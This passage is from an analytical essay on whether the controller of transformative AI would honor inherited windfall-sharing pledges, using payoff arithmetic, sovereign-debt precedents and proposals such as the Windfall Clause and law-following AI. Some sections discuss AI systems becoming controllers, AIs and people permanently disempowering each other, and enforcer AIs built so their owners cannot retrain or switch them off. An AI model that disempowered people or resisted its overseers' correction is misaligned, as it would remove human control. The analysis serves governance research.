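Here s is the 5,000 units the controller would give up by honoring the pledge, b is the yearly value of the cooperation it would lose by breaking the pledge, and β again measures its patience. The figures are only illustrative and assume that each unit is worth the same to the controller. With β = 0.95, the controller benefits from honoring the pledge only if others' cooperation is worth at least 263 units a year indefinitely. If the controller needs that cooperation for only five years, the cooperation must be worth about 1,160 units a year. For an impatient controller with β = 0.80, cooperation that lasts indefinitely must be worth at least 1,250 units a year.

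A defeated rival with 1 unit cannot offer benefits worth anything close to 263 units a year. If the controller honored the pledge, the rival would have 5,000 units, but it would need to provide benefits worth more than 5% of that every year. Cooperation that valuable is more likely to come from the controller's own side, such as the officials and engineers who keep its systems running.

A winner that values each extra unit of resources less than the one before will more readily give up half of what it has. On Forethought's scale, going from 10,000 units to 5,000 reduces the value of the winner's resources from 4 to 3.7, a loss of about 7.5%. That is a small loss for a controller with even a moderate need for allies. But it is still a loss, so a winner that needed nobody would share only if it cared about the recipients or about keeping promises.

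A controller that needed others only slightly would probably offer a small settlement. If their cooperation were worth 20 units a year and β were 0.95, it would pay at most 380 of the promised 5,000, a haircut of 92%. Russia's payment to France in 1997 would then be a better precedent than Hamilton's treatment of the American war debts.

### Why companies might sign and then renege

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models companies that race to build advanced AI and can move faster by neglecting safety. The winner takes the prize unless its system causes a disaster, in which case everyone gets nothing. A Windfall Clause makes losing the race less bad, so the leader can be more careful.

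Suppose the leader regards a rival's victory as 90% as bad as a disaster, and its lead is 45% of what it would have to give up for full safety. In the model, its chance of avoiding disaster is then 0.45 ÷ 0.9, or 50%. Now suppose all the companies pledge half the prize to causes that they value at 80 cents on the dollar. The leader's effective dislike of losing falls from 0.9 to 0.5, which raises its chance of avoiding disaster to 90%. Its expected payoff rises from 0.5 of the prize to 0.81, even though it would give away half the prize.

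The leader therefore has good reason to sign. But once it has won and avoided disaster, keeping the whole prize is worth 1, while honoring the pledge is worth 0.9. A new controller might also care less about the causes its predecessor chose. If it valued them at 10 cents on the dollar, honoring the pledge would be worth only 0.55.

Bova and colleagues find that companies in their model would rarely want to withdraw after learning who was ahead. This is encouraging, but it applies to companies that are still racing and at risk of disaster. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and renege.

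### Controllers who still need other people

A new controller's lead may be partial or insecure, so breaking the pledge might start a fight that it could lose. In that case, the table of odds applies again. A controller that cares about orders of magnitude would rather keep a guaranteed 5,000 units than fight with a 90% chance of winning. One that values every unit equally would fight as soon as its chances were better than even. Whether a controller honors the pledge therefore depends on how much risk it will accept as well as how strong it is.

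AI companies also need a lot of outside money. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) reports that Anthropic will probably spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the company's filing shows $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. A company in this position may have to raise money from investors as regularly as a government borrows from its lenders.

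However, dependence on investors would protect a sharing pledge less than it protects a debt, because investors and suppliers mainly want the company to keep its promises to them. A firm that leases data centers to the company wants its rent. Shareholders may even profit if a new board cancels a donation, because more of the company's value is left for them. A bondholder who sees a government default on someone else's bonds has reason to worry about his own, but a shareholder who sees a company abandon a charitable pledge has less reason to worry.

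Staff may be more willing to defend a pledge. O'Keefe and colleagues point to protests by researchers at Google and Microsoft over uses of their technology as a sign that many would prefer to work for a responsible company. If enough of them threatened to leave, a new controller might honor the pledge to keep them. Staff would lose this leverage if AI systems could do their work.

A controller might keep a pledge so that governments don't tax or seize the company. But a government that intervened would probably demand money for its own citizens. O'Keefe and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer a global pledge to national taxes, which would mostly benefit the country where the company is based. In the debt cases, successors tended to pay creditors who could withhold something the successors needed. An AI controller might likewise share generously with its home country and a few useful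 allies, and leave everyone else out.

A controller may also want other people to believe its own promises. It might ask a rival to stop racing in return for a guaranteed share of the benefits. If it had just disowned its predecessor's pledge, the rival would reasonably ask whether the controller's own successor would do the same. The promise might have to last for decades, so it would be worth little unless controllers habitually honored their predecessors' promises. Russia acquired a similar interest in old debts when it joined the Paris Club and wanted other governments to repay loans the Soviet Union had made.

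A new controller has this reason to honor inherited pledges only while it still wants something from people who are free to refuse. The reason is strongest for a leader that wants to end a race without a fight and weakest for one that has already won.

### Whether powerful AIs would keep to shared law

The new controllers might be AI systems themselves. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Prefer Law to Values* that people should worry less about sharing values with such systems than about sharing a law that keeps the peace and allows mutually beneficial trade. Powerful AIs would need such a law to deal with one another. If the same law protected human property, an AI that ignored human claims would weaken the rules that protected its own property.

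In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson applies this idea to promises between generations. He thinks older generations could pay younger ones to preserve particular loyalties, and that enforcing those contracts would be easier and safer than trying to prove that all future AIs will have good values. On this view, a sharing pledge would survive a change of controller because too many other arrangements depend on the same rules, which is also why pensions survive a change of government.

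One reader replied to Hanson that property is only a social convention. AIs that found human claims inconvenient could agree on laws that protected them but not people, without giving up law altogether. Congress likewise paid almost nothing on its Continental paper money without losing its credit. Hanson's argument also depends on there being several powerful AIs that need protection from each other, and a single dominant system would have no such need.

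In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to argue that under today's law, people and AIs would probably each do best by permanently disempowering the other, even though the conflict would harm both. AIs have little reason to preserve present law because it gives them no property to protect and no contracts to enforce. Salib and Goldstein would give AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue for harm, so that both sides could benefit from a long series of small trades. If they are right, AIs will respect shared law only if people first make sure that AIs benefit from it. Even then, the trades would have to remain valuable to AIs that had become far more capable than people.

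### Growth in step and staged terms

Rivals could try to prevent anyone from gaining a decisive advantage. Forethought suggests that two powers could agree to grow in proportion to each other, with each retaliating if the other grew too fast. This would work only if each could see what the other had, no single act of cheating could be decisive, and both cared enough about future cooperation.

The settlement inequality gives the largest gain from cheating that such a deal could withstand. If continued cooperation is worth 20 units a year to a power with β = 0.95, that power gains from cheating only if it can grab more than 380 units before the other side responds. The two powers would therefore need to keep the amount either could grab below 380 units.

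Arms control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union worked in roughly this way, with satellites and inspectors to check compliance. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defenses as well, so that each country remained vulnerable to retaliation. For AI, each power might keep a way to disable the other's systems.

This arrangement can bind a leader who never signed it, because anyone who took over one of the two powers would still face an armed rival that could retaliate. The danger, as Forethought acknowledges, is that a power could develop the decisive technology in secret. The arrangement would also do little to restrain a third party that overtook both signers.

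Under staged terms, a controller commits to less at any one time. Forethought suggests a deal that covers only the resources likely to be useful in the next 20 years or so, with new talks near the end of that period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, which may have made it easier for countries to sign before they knew what Antarctica was worth.

Yearly installments could have a similar advantage. Suppose that a controller needs other people for five years and that their cooperation is worth 270 units a year. It would not give up 5,000 units at once for their cooperation, but it would pay 250 a year if each payment secured the next year's cooperation. The recipients would get 1,250 units over the five years instead of nothing. But they could not collect the rest, so the installments would last only as long as the controller needed their cooperation.

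A new controller could also wait for the next round of talks and demand better terms without breaking a promise. If by then it had a 99% chance of winning everything, Forethought's formula implies that it would demand at least 91% of the resources. Before the talks, both sides might start racing to improve their bargaining positions, and the original deal could collapse.

### AI systems that enforce the deal

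Governments and companies could instead build their promises into the AI systems they rely on. Forethought describes systems that would retaliate against cheating even when their owner no longer wanted them to, or that would damage their owner's assets if the owner broke the deal. The Soviet Union's "Dead Hand" was a crude version, meant to ensure nuclear retaliation. An AI system could match its response to the size of the violation.

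An AI system built to enforce a pledge could bind a new controller who disagreed with the pledge, provided the controller could not retrain, replace or switch off the system. That condition would be hard to meet, because a controller is by definition whoever directs the most capable systems. Each side would also need to check that the other's system would enforce the deal, which might be as hard as checking for secret weapons. A system that enforced the deal too rigidly could punish a successor for departing from terms that no longer made sense to anyone.

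Rivals could also build a joint enforcer. Forethought imagines an impartial, AI-controlled military strong enough to deter either the United States or China from cheating. In the past, any world police force that powerful would have been worth capturing. Forethought hopes that the two countries could make the AIs tamper-proof and verify their motives. If this worked, the enforcer could hold a new government to the old one's pledge, but anyone who managed to capture it would become the new controller, and no stronger body would be left to enforce the pledge.

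Two powers could make a takeover less tempting by merging some functions, as European countries did with trade policy and, in some cases, currency. A new leader who wanted to break away would then have to rebuild whatever the two sides had shared. Forethought mentions a proposal for major powers to develop the most advanced AI jointly, which would make breaking away especially hard. But this dependence deters a break only while each side contributes something the other cannot easily replace.

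O'Keefe has separately proposed "law-following AI", AI agents that obey the law even when their owners don't want them to. He imagines two companies that agree to share profits so that neither has to race. One fears that the other's AI will earn money outside the company and secretly send it to shareholders, or corrupt the courts. To prevent this, both companies would use only law-following agents and let a neutral inspector check them. They would instruct the agents to treat themselves as bound by the agreement and to resolve any ambiguity in favor of restraint. Neither company could use AI to gain an advantage in court unless the other had equal access to it.

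O'Keefe's proposal could work well after an ordinary change of ownership. The company would still be a party to the contract, and its law-following AI agents would refuse to help the new owners evade it. A government that took over the company would be harder to restrain, because it could change the law and the agents would presumably follow the new one. Anyone who could retrain the agents could also make them stop following the law, so the proposal depends on inspections continuing after the takeover.

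### Contracts and shares handed over in advance

Unlike an informal pledge, a contract binds a company no matter who runs it. New directors inherit the company's obligations, just as a new government of the same state inherits the old one's. But the company can still break the contract if the penalty is small enough.

Suppose that a company owes $488 billion under the Windfall Clause. If it refuses to pay, it will spend $5 billion on lawyers and face a 30% chance that a court orders it to pay in full. Refusing will cost it about $151 billion on average, $337 billion less than paying. It would have a financial reason to pay only if the chance of losing in court were at least about 99%. A penalty on top of the debt would deter it at lower odds, but English courts will not enforce a penalty that is out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest in performance.

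The courts may also underestimate what the beneficiaries have lost. If the company breaks the contract before the windfall arrives, a judge may dismiss the windfall as too speculative. The contract could name a panel of experts to value the claim, although the company would try to fill it with skeptics. An English court could order the company to keep its promise, but generally won't if the beneficiaries gave nothing in return. The drafters should therefore make the pledge part of an exchange.

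The company might also sell its AI systems to a buyer that never signed the pledge. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the company would gain nothing by doing so. If the systems are worth $3 trillion, it should refuse any lower price, and the clause will apply to its profit from the sale. This argument holds only if both sides know what the systems are worth. If a buyer pays $3 trillion for systems that later prove to be worth $30 trillion, the pledge does not cover the other $27 trillion. English courts would be unlikely to undo the sale if the buyer had acted in good faith. A government that seized the systems might pay nothing for them, in which case the company would have no proceeds to share under the clause.

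O'Keefe and colleagues recognize that a very powerful company could also bribe or threaten judges. They suggest choosing countries with reliable courts, and giving the organizations that distribute the windfall access to any AI that would help the company in a lawsuit. They also suggest giving those organizations a stake in the company. If an independent body received the shares before anyone knew how valuable they would become, a new controller would have to take them back to break the pledge. Courts and other shareholders would have more reason to resist that than a simple failure to pay.

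Creditors of unreliable governments wanted something similar when they demanded immediate cash or a claim on customs revenue. Anthropic's fund does not yet offer this protection, because the company wholly owns it. The fund would be safer with an independent owner, but not safe from a controller strong enough to ignore the courts. O'Keefe and colleagues also recommend that any such shares carry no votes, partly to avoid legal difficulties. The recipients would then have a claim on the profits but could not vote against a takeover that threatened that claim.
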